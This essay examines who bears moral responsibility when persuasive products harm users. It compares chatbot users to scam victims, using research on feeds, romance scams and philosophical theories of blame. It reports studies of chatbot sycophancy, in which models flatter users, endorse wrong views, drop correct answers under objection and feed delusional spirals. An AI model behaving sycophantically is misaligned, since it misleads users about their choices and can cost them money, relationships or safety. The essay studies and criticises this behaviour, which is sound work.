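# Who is responsible when persuasive technology harms its users: companies, users and the comparison with scams

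## Persuasive products, affirming chatbots and the question of blame

Persuasive technology is any product designed to change what its users believe, feel or do. Examples include slot machines and pulse monitors that beep when a jogger slows down. Some of these products harm their users, and it is unclear who is responsible, because the company built the product and earns money from it, but the user chose to use it and often chose to act on its output.

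One argument, the scam analogy, compares harmed users to fraud victims. People who lose money to a con artist seem to deserve little or no blame because they lacked knowledge that the con artist had. If a company knows how its product affects people and its users do not, the users seem to deserve the same leniency. The analogy rests partly on moral claims and partly on facts about the products, the companies and what a user could have noticed.

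### Captology, feeds and chatbots

The study of persuasive technology began in the late 1990s with B. J. Fogg, a researcher at Stanford University. In *Captology*, Fogg (1997) coined the title word from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". The early examples were benign, such as a CD-ROM to make children want fruit and vegetables. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to change or strengthen what people do, feel or think. This definition matters for blame because an attempt requires someone who intends it. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas without persuading them. Since machines have no intentions, a computer counts as persuasive only when some person means it to change people. That person may be its maker, someone who gives it to another person, or a user who adopts it to change a habit.

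Fogg also listed who gained and who lost from a product. A computerised slot machine with animation and narration benefited the manufacturer and the casino, while the gambler lost money and time. Fogg thought this kind of imbalance helps to show why a product is ethically questionable. By 1999 the field had a first set of ethical principles for designers.

The argument today is mostly about attention-holding feeds and affirming chatbots. An attention-holding feed is an endless stream of posts or videos. Software chooses each item by predicting what will keep the particular viewer watching, and the company sells advertising shown during that time. An affirming chatbot tends to agree with, praise or validate its users more than the facts support, a tendency called sycophancy.

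The feed fits Fogg's definition easily, because its makers intend people to stay. The chatbot is a harder case. A company that tunes a chatbot so that people like it and return intends to change behaviour, so the product qualifies on that ground. But perhaps nobody at the company wanted users to believe anything false, and the chatbot's agreement with them may be a by-product of the tuning. A con artist can't offer that excuse, because he intends to deceive people.

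Flattery from a computer can work even on people who know it is empty. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people do a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, neutral feedback, or praise they knew was unrelated to their performance. Those who got the empty praise felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than those who got neutral feedback. The sample was small, but larger experiments with modern chatbots have had similar results.

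*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of 11 chatbot models with human judgments on thousands of requests for advice and accounts of people's conduct. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for models of late 2026. In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed them or did not. Those who were affirmed rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The experiment measured what people said they were willing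 to do after a single chat, so these results don't show serious or lasting harm.

In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief over a long exchange until the user holds it firmly. Stanford University (2026) described a research team's collection of such conversations, whose outcomes included ruined relationships and careers and one death by suicide. Some cases of this kind have reached the courts.

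### Why chatbots become sycophantic

The company that builds a chatbot, its developer, trains it in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows it examples of good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. People tend to like agreement, so this last stage rewards agreeable answers. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, gave this explanation in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

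Much of the evidence for sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases such a leaning. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training. The developer first fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. In the idealised case, training then multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*βr*), where *β* sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers,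 and rescales the results to sum to one. Agreement with a user's mistake therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weight *e*^(*βr*) than correcting ones. For example, if a chatbot endorses a certain mistake half the time, and every endorsing answer scores one point more than every correcting one, training with *β* = 1 raises the endorsing share to about 73%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score sycophantic answers higher. For each of a set of questions in which the user states a wrong belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from many, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

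In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (autumn 2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues dispute how much of the effect comes from this last stage. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine. The researchers acknowledge that a sizable part of the earlier training data came from large commercial models that had gone through preference training themselves, so human approval may already have influenced the small models indirectly.

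The answer may also differ by behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models and found that models already defer to claims in the question after pre-training, while their tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objects comes mostly from later stages.

Training does not account for all of chatbots' unwarranted agreement with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, found that raters only weakly preferred validating answers, and that this preference was often strongest where the user was right. However, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, decides whether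 to supply such a profile, and is often also the developer.

The dispute over what causes sycophancy affects who is responsible for it. If it comes from human approval, as the older account holds, a company can reply that it gave people what they like. That reply is weaker if sycophancy comes from the choice of training texts or from a decision to give the model the user's profile, because users made neither choice. Yang and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about training data. But even if approval is the cause, the developer decided to train on it, so the reply was never strong.

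### Ana, Ben and four senses of "responsible"

In one hypothetical case, a fraudster posing as an investment adviser persuades Ana to send him £10,000 for an investment that does not exist, and she never gets the money back. In another, Ben describes a business idea to a chatbot, which praises it for three weeks. He then puts £10,000 into the venture, which was hopeless from the start, and loses it all. The company behind the chatbot receives none of that money. Ana and Ben lose the same amount, so any difference in how we judge them must come from something else.

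The question of who is responsible for Ben's loss involves at least four separate questions. One is who caused it. Ben did, by paying, and the company did too if he would not have paid without the praise. Many people can count as causes of the same loss, and the friend who first suggested going into business may be one of them.

Another question is who deserves blame. Being morally responsible for an outcome, in this sense, means being a fitting target of blame or praise for it. A person can cause a disaster without being morally responsible for it. For example, a driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars may have done nothing wrong.

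Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, and it can exist without moral blame. An employer may have to pay for the damage a careless employee does on the job, even if the employer chose and trained that employee well.

Finally, someone may have a duty to prevent the next such loss, even if they did nothing wrong in the past. A company that could not have known about Ben's case may still have to act once it learns of it.

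People often confuse these when they argue about persuasive products. "He did it himself" is a claim about cause, but people offer it as if it settled blame. The scam analogy is about blame. Saying that Ana was not to blame does not by itself show that her bank, or anyone else, owes her £10,000.

### Control, knowledge and shared fault

Philosophers have usually set two conditions on blame, and both go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person acted freely, without being forced or compelled. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew what they were doing and what would likely result.

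Ignorance is culpable, and so does not excuse, when it results from a person's own earlier failure. A driver who changes lanes without checking the mirror, for example, deserves blame despite not knowing that a cyclist was alongside. For a company, the equivalent question is whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonably careful company in its position could have expected this kind of harm, even if nobody at the company did.

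Ana had control over the transfer, since nobody forced her to make it, but she did not know that the adviser was a fraud. Ben's excuse, if he has one, is also a lack of knowledge. He took the chatbot's praise as evidence about his business when it was largely an effect of how the developer had built the chatbot. Someone who scrolls through a feed until three in the morning often has a different excuse. He may know that the feed is keeping him awake and say that he found it hard to stop, which is a claim about control. An argument based on missing knowledge therefore fits the affirming chatbot better than the feed.

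Under the legal rule of comparative fault, a court can divide fault between the parties and reduce the victim's compensation by the victim's share. If a court put 30% of the fault for Ben's £10,000 loss on him and 70% on the company, he would recover £7,000.

### The scam analogy, step by step

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. A scam victim such as Ana deserves little or no blame for the loss. (Moral.)
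2. What excuses the victim is a lack of knowledge that the scammer had and that the victim could not reasonably have obtained. (Moral.)
3. There is a similar knowledge gap between companies and users: the company knows far more than the user about how its product influences people. (Factual.)
4. Users could not close that gap by taking reasonable care. (Factual, apart from the word "reasonable".)
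5. No other difference between the scam victim and the harmed user makes the user more blameworthy. (Moral.)

Conclusion: a user harmed by a persuasive product deserves little or no blame for the harm.

Few people will dispute the first premise in a case like Ana's. Rejecting it risks victim blaming, which means holding a wronged person more at fault for the wrong than their conduct warrants. The second premise is weaker than it looks. Someone can agree that Ana is blameless, but because the adviser lied to her or set out to take her money. If that is what excuses her, nothing yet follows about Ben, since perhaps nobody lied to him.

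The third premise can be true to different degrees. Specialists still disagree about which stage of training makes chatbots flatter people, so developers presumably don't fully understand the mechanism. But a company can know that its chatbot flatters users without knowing why, just as a con artist can exploit trust without understanding how it works. For the knowledge gap, knowing that the chatbot flatters users probably matters more than knowing the mechanism.

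The fourth premise mixes empirical and moral questions. Experiments can measure how many users notice flattery and whether a warning helps them, but they cannot settle how hard Ben should have looked before he spent £10,000, or whether three weeks of unbroken praise should have prompted him to ask a friend.

The conclusion shows only that the user is not to blame. Blaming the company requires a separate argument that it had control over the flattery and could have foreseen the harm. Without that argument, Ben and the company might both be blameless, and the loss of his £10,000 would be a misfortune.

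## Philosophical arguments on dividing responsibility between persuader and persuaded

In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), two members of Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, set out ethical principles, starting from ordinary persuasion between people. They agree with the ethicist Kenneth Andersen that everyone involved in persuasion is fully accountable for its outcome, at least in most simple cases. In their example, Brian convinces Fannie to murder Jeff. Being persuaded does not make Fannie less responsible, since she made the choice herself. Brian is also responsible, perhaps to a large degree.

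Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander apply the same view to machines. A slot machine that entices people to gamble away their savings, they argue, is not at fault. Its creators and purchasers are responsible for the motives, methods and results they put into it, and they share responsibility with the gamblers for the decision to gamble, just as if a person had done the persuading.

Andersen's view seems to count against the scam analogy, but it is most plausible for people who know what they are doing when they give in. Fannie knew that she was killing someone. Brian changed her mind about whether to do it, but she still understood the act. If he had told her that the gun was a stage prop, and she had good reason to believe him, hardly anyone would call her a murderer. Ben did not know that the praise was worth so little as evidence, so even if Fannie is fully responsible, he may not be. The man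 who scrolls until three in the morning, knowing what the feed is doing to his sleep, is closer to Fannie, unless he really could not stop.

### Which outcomes the designer answers for

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander sort the results of persuasion by whether the designer intended them, whether a designer could reasonably have predicted them, and whether they are ethical.

| Outcome | Ethical | Unethical |
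|---|---|---|
| Intended | Designer is praiseworthy | Designer is responsible and at fault |
| Unintended, reasonably predictable | Designer is not responsible | Designer is responsible and at fault |
| Unintended, not reasonably predictable | Designer is not responsible | Designer is not responsible |

In their example, a person persuades a stranger to eat more fruit, and the stranger eats a kumquat, has a severe allergic reaction and dies. The persuader is not responsible for the death because few people are allergic to kumquats, but would be if the allergy were common.

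Ben's loss belongs in the middle row. If nobody at the company wanted him to waste £10,000, the company's fault depends on whether it could reasonably have predicted that some users would act on empty praise. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander think reasonable prediction takes significant user testing, so designers can't avoid responsibility by not testing.

The kumquat example needs an adjustment for products with very many users, because a harm that is rare for each user can still be predictable for the company. Suppose one person in a million has the allergy. Someone who offers a kumquat to one stranger can ignore the risk. A company that persuades 100 million people to eat kumquats should expect about 100 severe reactions, even though it doesn't know who will have them.

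Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander end with a golden rule that the creators of a persuasive technology should never try to persuade anyone of something they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. They draw support from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would accept if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. Someone who might be either the persuader or the target would want the persuasion to benefit both.

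The rule that designers should not persuade others in ways they would not accept themselves allows exceptions. A father who smokes a pack a day might design a product to make his teenage son give up cigarettes, though he would not agree to the same treatment. He breaks the rule, but that is only a reason to examine his design more closely.

The golden rule does not clearly cover Ben's case, because it concerns what creators try to bring about. A company that never tried to make anyone invest in a hopeless business has not broken it. The rule counts more strongly against the method of praising plans regardless of merit, since developers would presumably not agree to have their own plans praised that way, especially when their savings were at stake.

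Two other principles are closer to Ben's complaint. Creators should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal, and their products must not misinform people in order to persuade them. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander reasoned that people expect some dishonesty from other people and watch for signs such as sweating or a trembling voice, but do not expect it from technology and have no instinct for detecting it there. Users in 2026 have probably heard that chatbots make mistakes, so the claim about expectations may be out of date. However, someone watching for wrong dates and invented quotations may still not suspect that a chatbot's enthusiasm is unreliable.

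### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

If Brian and Fannie are each fully responsible for the same murder, responsibility can't be a fixed total in which a larger share for one person leaves less for the others. Some philosophers call the assumption that it is fixed the "pie fallacy". In their view, a person's responsibility depends on their own connection to the outcome: how much their action contributed, how freely they acted and what they could have foreseen.

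Suppose an arsonist sets a fire in a barn that is enough to destroy it. Now suppose that a stranger, unaware of him, lights an equally destructive fire at the other end at the same moment. The first arsonist's actions, reasons and expectations are the same in both cases, so it would be strange if the stranger's fire halved his responsibility.

If instead neither fire could have destroyed the barn alone, each arsonist contributed only part of what destroyed it and is plausibly less responsible than a sole arsonist would be. But this reduction does not depend on the other arsonist's guilt. If lightning had started the second fire, the first arsonist's contribution would have been just as small.

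The same test works for Ben. If he had been misled by an honest misprint in a table of trade statistics rather than by a chatbot, and relying on it had been equally reasonable, he would have the same excuse, although nobody would have wronged him. His excuse depends on his own situation, including the evidence he had and the checks he could have made. So we can blame the company more without blaming him less, and proof of the company's guilt does not clear him. A campaigner who defends users only by describing what the company did wrong leaves out half of the argument, as does a company that answers criticism only by describing how careless its users were.

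Blame often seems to move between persuader and persuaded because a single fact can affect how much each is to blame. If a company hides that its chatbot flatters people, the company is more to blame for hiding it, and users are less to blame because the flattery is harder to notice.

Money is different, because the parts of a £10,000 loss have to add up to £10,000. Suppose we could score blame, and let *b* be Ben's score and *c* the company's. If a court divides the loss in proportion to blame, Ben bears the fraction

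*b* / (*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 8, Ben bears a third of the loss, or about £3,333. If new documents show that the company behaved worse than anyone thought, and *c* rises to 12, he bears a quarter, or £2,500. The cake picture is therefore correct for dividing money, since Ben's share of the loss falls even though his conduct and blame have not changed.

The philosophical point has a practical use, even though lawsuits over persuasive products are usually about money. Readers and newspapers would be wrong to treat a court's percentages as measurements of blame.

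If the company's score were zero and Ben's were tiny, the formula would assign him the whole loss, because somebody has to bear it. Fines, apologies and orders to change a product have no fixed total either. A regulator can fine the company far more than £10,000 without implying anything about Ben. Experiments with mock jurors can test whether people separate blame from money in practice.

### Trust in a product that persuades

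What Ben could reasonably have done depends partly on how much trust the product required of him. In *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, Nickel and Spahn analyse trust as both a judgment that something is reliable enough to depend on and an expectation that one is entitled to a certain performance. That expectation explains why people who trust a thing blame it when it fails. If a rung snaps on a new ladder, the man climbing it blames the ladder rather than himself or his luck, as he would if he had knowingly climbed a rotten one.

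Trusting a person involves more than relying on a ladder to hold. It can include expecting that the person will take one's interests into account or shares one's values. Nickel and Spahn think that persuasive technology, which steers people's behaviour, needs this richer kind of trust. Their sincerity requirement is that the product should serve a moral value that the user accepts, or would accept in principle.

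Nickel and Spahn worry that users usually cannot check whether a designer has guessed their values correctly. In symmetrical communication, each side can weigh the other's reasons, answer back and perhaps change the other's mind. Most persuasive products communicate only in one direction, so the designer has to guess the users' values in advance and the users have to trust that guess more or less blindly. With another person, we can state our expectations and see whether that person adapts. Nickel and Spahn therefore recommend products that respond to the user's values and preferences.

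Affirming chatbots pose a problem for this remedy. They respond, remember what the user wants and adapt, so they appear to offer the symmetry that a dashboard light lacks. But a chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects is not weighing the objection. It also passes the test we use on people. If Ben asks the chatbot for honest criticism, it may thank him for his maturity, list two small weaknesses and go on praising the plan. Adaptation is evidence of good faith only if it sometimes leads to an answer the user did not want.

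*Moralische Maschinen?* (Spahn, 2011), a German conference paper, sets out fuller conditions for acceptable persuasion. It draws on discourse ethics, a theory developed by Jürgen Habermas and others, which holds that anyone who communicates implicitly makes certain claims and has to live up to them. Spahn applied four such claims to persuasive products.

- **Comprehensibility.** Users must be able to understand the feedback. Honda's Insight hybrid car had a speedometer that glowed green when the driver saved fuel and turned blue when the driver wasted it, and a driver has to grasp such a signal at a glance.
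- **Truth.** The feedback must be correct. An electricity meter should show actual consumption, even if an exaggerated figure would make people save more.
- **Sincerity.** Machines can't be sincere, so this condition applies to the designer, the manufacturer and whoever puts the product into use. Users must be able to trust that the persuasion is in their interest.
- **Appropriateness.** Persuasion must be a fitting means in the situation, compared with leaving people alone or compelling them.

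Spahn noticed that truth is hard to check when feedback takes a social form. A meter reading in kilowatt-hours is either right or wrong, but when a cartoon figure cheers "Super!", it is unclear what level of consumption counts as super and who decided that. Ben likewise could easily understand "This is a brilliant idea", but he had no standard to compare it with. The praise also fails the sincerity condition if the company tuned the chatbot to keep him coming back. Spahn's remedies include involving users in the design and letting them adjust the persuasion or switch it off.

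*Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?* objects that discourse ethics suits only a few kinds of persuasion, because most persuasive products give people no reasons or arguments. The objection is fair for slot machines and endless feeds, but weaker for chatbots, which give many reasons. Still, these four conditions are tests of the persuader's conduct, and a company can violate all of them even when a particular user understands what it is doing and keeps using the product anyway.

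### Chatbots compared with novels and video games

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed argument about companies and chatbot users in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*. They ask who is responsible when conversations with a chatbot lead users to harm themselves or others. They start from Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, to which their title alludes. Its hero kills himself, and after the novel appeared in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men.

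Voinea and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. A cup that serves as a stethoscope in such a game is a prop, an object that makes certain things true within the game. A novel is also a prop, and its text can make it true in the story that a character has epilepsy, for example. Readers can feel fear or grief without believing that any of it happened.

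On this account, the prop in a chatbot conversation is the text the model generates. A user can treat the chatbot as a friend or lover without believing that it is one. Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo, said that she did not believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were. The account explains how a chatbot can deeply move people who are not deluded about what it is.

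Voinea and colleagues then compare the three media on four dimensions.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Total over the text, very little after publication | Sets the rules and can update them; players can modify some games | Sets the starting personality and limits and can update them; users shape much of the output |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with each exchange and adapts to the user |
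| User's engagement | Passive | Active within the rules | Active, with the user as co-creator |
| Experience | Separate sittings with natural stopping points | Varies by game | Potentially continuous, at any hour |

From left to right, creators have less direct say over the content. Voinea and colleagues argue that this does not in itself make them less responsible, because they have a duty of care. On this argument, everyone has a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. Someone who fails in that duty is morally responsible for the harm, provided they could have prevented it.

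Novelists have little knowledge of how individual readers will respond and little control over a book after publication. Goethe could not know how a given reader would take *Werther*, and he could change the book only by publishing a revised edition. Novelists therefore owe only basic care, such as leaving out material they know could lead to harm. Game developers have more knowledge and control. Riot Games, for example, used data on players' behaviour in League of Legends to identify abusive conduct and intervene automatically.

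AI companies have the most responsibility. They can monitor conversations as they happen, detect recurring kinds of harm across many users and change the product within days. When the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, noticed that it was sexually harassing users, they reduced its capacity for erotic role-play. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies can foresee general categories of harm even if they can't predict a particular conversation, and that imperfect control over outputs doesn't excuse them from using the control they have.

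Voinea and colleagues add a separate argument about design. Novels have covers and chapters, and games have loading screens, which remind people that they are entering or leaving a fiction. Chatbot conversations look like an exchange of messages with a friend. Chatbots also remember earlier conversations, imitate empathy and may tell a user how much they missed him yesterday. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction, because the design weakens the barrier between the story and the user's life. They presume that companies make these choices deliberately, for commercial reasons. If so, a company can hardly claim to be surprised when some users stop separating the two.

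On this view, a company is to blame if it fails to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harms. These steps include reminding users that the character is fictional, setting limits for minors, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The company is not to blame for every harm that follows from a conversation, since some harms are unpredictable and no precaution removes all risk. If grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts, it may have to withdraw the product.

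The weakest part of the argument is probably its reliance on monitoring. To watch for signs of distress, a company has to analyse some of people's most private conversations, and many users would object. Voinea and colleagues also concede that monitoring tools struggle with sarcasm, idiom and context. The argument from design depends less on how much companies learned from their data, which is a factual question, because a company knows what it built without reading anyone's messages.

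### Does the user's part in the story move responsibility back?

A chatbot user helps to write the story, unlike a reader of *Werther*. One could argue that the user therefore takes over some of the author's responsibility. If a man spends a month steering a companion character towards violence, he has chosen much of what the character ends up saying to him.

How far Ben's part in the conversations counts against him depends on what he understood he was contributing. Someone who deliberately gets round a chatbot's safety limits, knowing what they are for, has both control and knowledge, and is responsible for what he obtains. Ben also supplied the material for his conversations, but he did so by describing his business and asking what the chatbot thought. The chatbot's tendency to praise his business came from the company. He could not have known from his own messages that the chatbot would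 have praised a very different plan in a similar way.

Co-creation also does not make the harm less foreseeable for the company, which designed the product for users to shape. Blame is not a fixed sum, so more blame for the user does not automatically mean less for the company. The user's steering reduces the company's blame only if it made the harm impossible to prevent with reasonable precautions.

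A harder objection is that users know the character is unreal. If Ayrin knows that Leo is make-believe, nobody has deceived her, and she looks much less like the victim of a scam. Voinea and colleagues credit users with knowing that they are playing, but also blame companies for blurring the line between play and reality. These positions seem to conflict, because a user who no longer sees that line is no longer engaged in make-believe.

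The two claims are compatible if users can know that a speaker is fictional and still be misled by it about the real world. A reader of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* knows that Prince Myshkin never existed but may still pick up beliefs about nineteenth-century Russia, some of them false. In the same way, a woman may know that her companion is software and still accept its opinion that her sister is jealous of her. Knowing that the speaker is fictional protects her only if she also discounts what it says about her life. Even that may not be enough, since people in Fogg and Nass's experiment felt better after receiving praise they knew was empty.

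The comparison with fiction mostly fails for Ben. He asked the chatbot a practical question and took the answer as information, as he might have with a reference book. He was not pretending that it was a business adviser. A notice that everything the characters say is made up would suit Leo, but a company could hardly put one on a product it sells as a source of answers. The duty of care does not depend on the comparison, though, because foreseeability and control are as relevant to a reference book as to a novel. A publisher who can correct every copy overnight bears more responsibility than one who can't.

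### When nobody seems responsible, or the wrong person does

These arguments all depend on someone having been able to foresee the harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned that assumption for machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer describes how it behaves and the operator takes responsibility for using it accordingly. If the machine behaves differently, we excuse the operator and hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias argued that this practice fails when a machine's behaviour changes with experience, because the manufacturer or operator is in principle unable to predict what it will do and therefore can't be morally responsible or liable for it. The machine is not a fitting target of blame either, so nobody is responsible. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with this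 responsibility gap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument as the claim that the less people can directly control or intervene in a technology's behaviour, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version treats responsibility as a matter of degree, so it allows for partial gaps, and it makes the company's power to intervene after release important.

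The premise about prediction could refer to individual outputs or to general patterns. A developer can't predict which sentence a chatbot will produce for Ben next Tuesday, but it may well be able to predict that the chatbot will overpraise many business plans. Similarly, a casino knows that some gamblers will lose their houses, even though it can't tell which ones. Blame usually requires foresight only of the kind of harm. After researchers documented sycophancy in 2023, developers could no longer call it unforeseeable. A responsibility gap is more likely when a new behaviour first appears, before anyone has had a reason to test for it.

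Responsibility gaps can also arise in a company that uses no machine learning. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after setting out with its bow doors open. Prosecutions of senior staff failed partly because communication within the company was so poor that prosecutors could not show that those staff knew of earlier incidents. The company's own failings caused this ignorance, so it is a poor excuse for the company. An AI company would be in a similar position if users' complaints never reached its safety team.

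Even if a real gap existed, that would not mean the user is to blame. Ben knew far less about the system than its developer did. If unpredictability excuses the people who built and tested it, there is a stronger case for excusing him, unless his own conversation contained warnings that they never saw. Nobody would then be to blame for his £10,000 loss, though a law could still make the company pay. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias himself said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

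Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, has described the opposite danger, that blame lands on the wrong person. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, while the system and its makers keep their reputation. For example, a safety driver may sit for hours in a self-driving car and then have two seconds to react when it makes a mistake. The driver's failure is the easiest to see because the driver was closest to the wheel.

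An ordinary chatbot user is in some ways worse placed than that driver, who at least has training, wages and a job description. When a company puts a line under the chat window asking people to check important answers, it gives its customers the job of supervising the system, and if something goes wrong, it can point out that they did not do it. Ben's payment was the last step before the loss and the only one that left a bank record with his name on it. That makes his part conspicuous, but it does not show how much he could have known or done. Being closest to the loss does not clear him either, because the person nearest to a failure has sometimes ignored an obvious warning.

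## Whether scam victims share responsibility for their losses

The scam analogy assumes that a victim such as Ana deserves little or no blame. This is easy to accept because she dealt with one fraudster, paid once, and received no warning. It is harder to accept for many real victims, some of whom pay the same fraudster ten times or pay after the police have told them it is a scam.

In *Online Romance Scams And Victimhood* (2019), the philosopher Tom Sorell and the psychologist Monica Whitty ask whether victims of these scams share responsibility with the scammer for their losses. They combine qualitative research on victims with the philosophical theory of excuses.

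### Victims who keep paying

In a romance scam, a criminal sets up a false profile on a dating site, perhaps with stolen photographs of a retired soldier living abroad. He sends romantic messages every day until the target falls in love with the person he has invented. He then proposes a meeting, but always claims to need money to make it possible. After the target pays, he cancels at the last moment, often claiming a new emergency that requires more money. Individual losses range from £50 to £240,000, and some victims continue to grieve for the invented person.

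Sorell and Whitty take their account of these stages from *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013), for which Whitty interviewed 20 people, only some of whom had lost money. The interviews suggested that near-wins keep victims paying, much as they keep gamblers playing. Twenty interviews can show how victims come to pay again, but they are too few to show how common each pattern is.

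Three sorts of case make people doubt that the victim is simply a victim:

- **Many payments in one scam.** The victim pays again and again for meetings that never happen.
- **Repeat victims.** The victim loses money in one romance scam and later falls for another.
- **Warned victims.** The authorities tell the victim personally that this relationship is a scam, and the victim pays anyway.

In many of these cases the victim seems to pay willingly and promptly, and Sorell and Whitty think this shows enough agency to make the victim partly responsible. They judge first-time victims more gently. Scammers have refined their pitches over years and invest in good websites and telephone answering services, which they probably wouldn't do if their targets checked nothing.

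When Sorell and Whitty say that a scam victim shares responsibility, they mean that some fault belongs on her record. That does not necessarily make it appropriate for anyone to blame her. One can therefore accept that a warned victim shares responsibility in this sense and still think that her family should not reproach her.

To decide how much fault to record against the victim, they weigh the obstacles to avoiding the scam against the aids that could have helped her avoid it. The main obstacle is that grooming looks like courtship, which is gratifying and seems the opposite of harmful. Aids include an earlier bad experience, sceptical friends and explicit warnings. An obstacle alone does not clear the victim, since it may be small or she may have had help getting past it. The more aids she ignored, the more responsible she is. Compulsion, coercion and excusable mistakes count in her favour.

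They also checked how much help a dozen dating sites gave in early 2017. Most did not draw attention to the danger of requests for money, and what information they had was usually behind links in the small print. Online daters know that profiles can be false. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 54% said that someone had seriously misrepresented themselves in a profile. But sceptical daters tend to arrange a meeting quickly to test the profile. The people who fall for scams are more often those who form intense relationships entirely online, many of them shy or lonely, so the people most at risk may benefit least from common knowledge about false profiles.

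Sorell and Whitty conclude that victims sometimes share responsibility, but that their loss can be far out of proportion to their imprudence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 people who offer investments like Ana's is a fraud, and that she skips a ten-minute check before sending £10,000. The expected cost of skipping it is £10,000 × 1/1,000, or £10. Her carelessness is small, and most people who are equally careless lose nothing. Now suppose that her bank calls to say that this adviser is a fraud, and that such calls are right nine times out of ten. The expected cost of paying rises to £9,000, so her imprudence is now nearly as large as her loss. A warning therefore makes a great difference to her responsibility, provided she has reason to believe it. If the adviser has already told her that banks invent such stories to keep their customers' money, the warning helps her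 less than it seems to.

### Belief without enough evidence

The classic case for blaming people for what they believe is *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford. Clifford describes a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is fit to carry emigrants across the ocean. The shipowner talks himself out of his doubts, sincerely comes to believe that the ship is safe, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths because his evidence gave him no right to that belief, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. He concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

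According to Sorell and Whitty, romance scam victims who miss the signs of a scam violate norms for forming beliefs and responding to evidence, and give too little weight to their own future interests. But love relaxes the norms of belief. Someone who demanded documents before helping a partner in trouble would be a poor partner. The victim often behaves as a lover morally should, but we can still criticise her love for resting on so many false beliefs. Once attached, she may be unable to weigh the evidence well enough to save herself, even if she knows she is in a scam.

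Ana was not in love, so she can't use this defence, but she has a similar one. People use advisers so that they don't have to do the work themselves. That is a good reason not to check an adviser's forecasts, but a poor reason not to check whether he is an adviser at all.

Clifford's rule is also too strict for ordinary life. Like nearly everyone, Ana takes her doctor's qualifications on trust, and she would get little done if she checked every such claim. How much evidence she needs presumably depends on what is at stake and how easy the evidence is to get.

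In *Betting on Scams*, Levy (2025) doubts that all victims believe the scammer's story. His main example is Eve, who was lonely after her marriage broke down and met "Michael" on a dating app. Michael said he was a soldier in South Sudan. He sent her a picture of a rusty box full of gold bars and asked for £5,000 to ship them to England. Eve never sent the £5,000, but she repeatedly sent smaller sums, including £1,200 towards his journey to join her.

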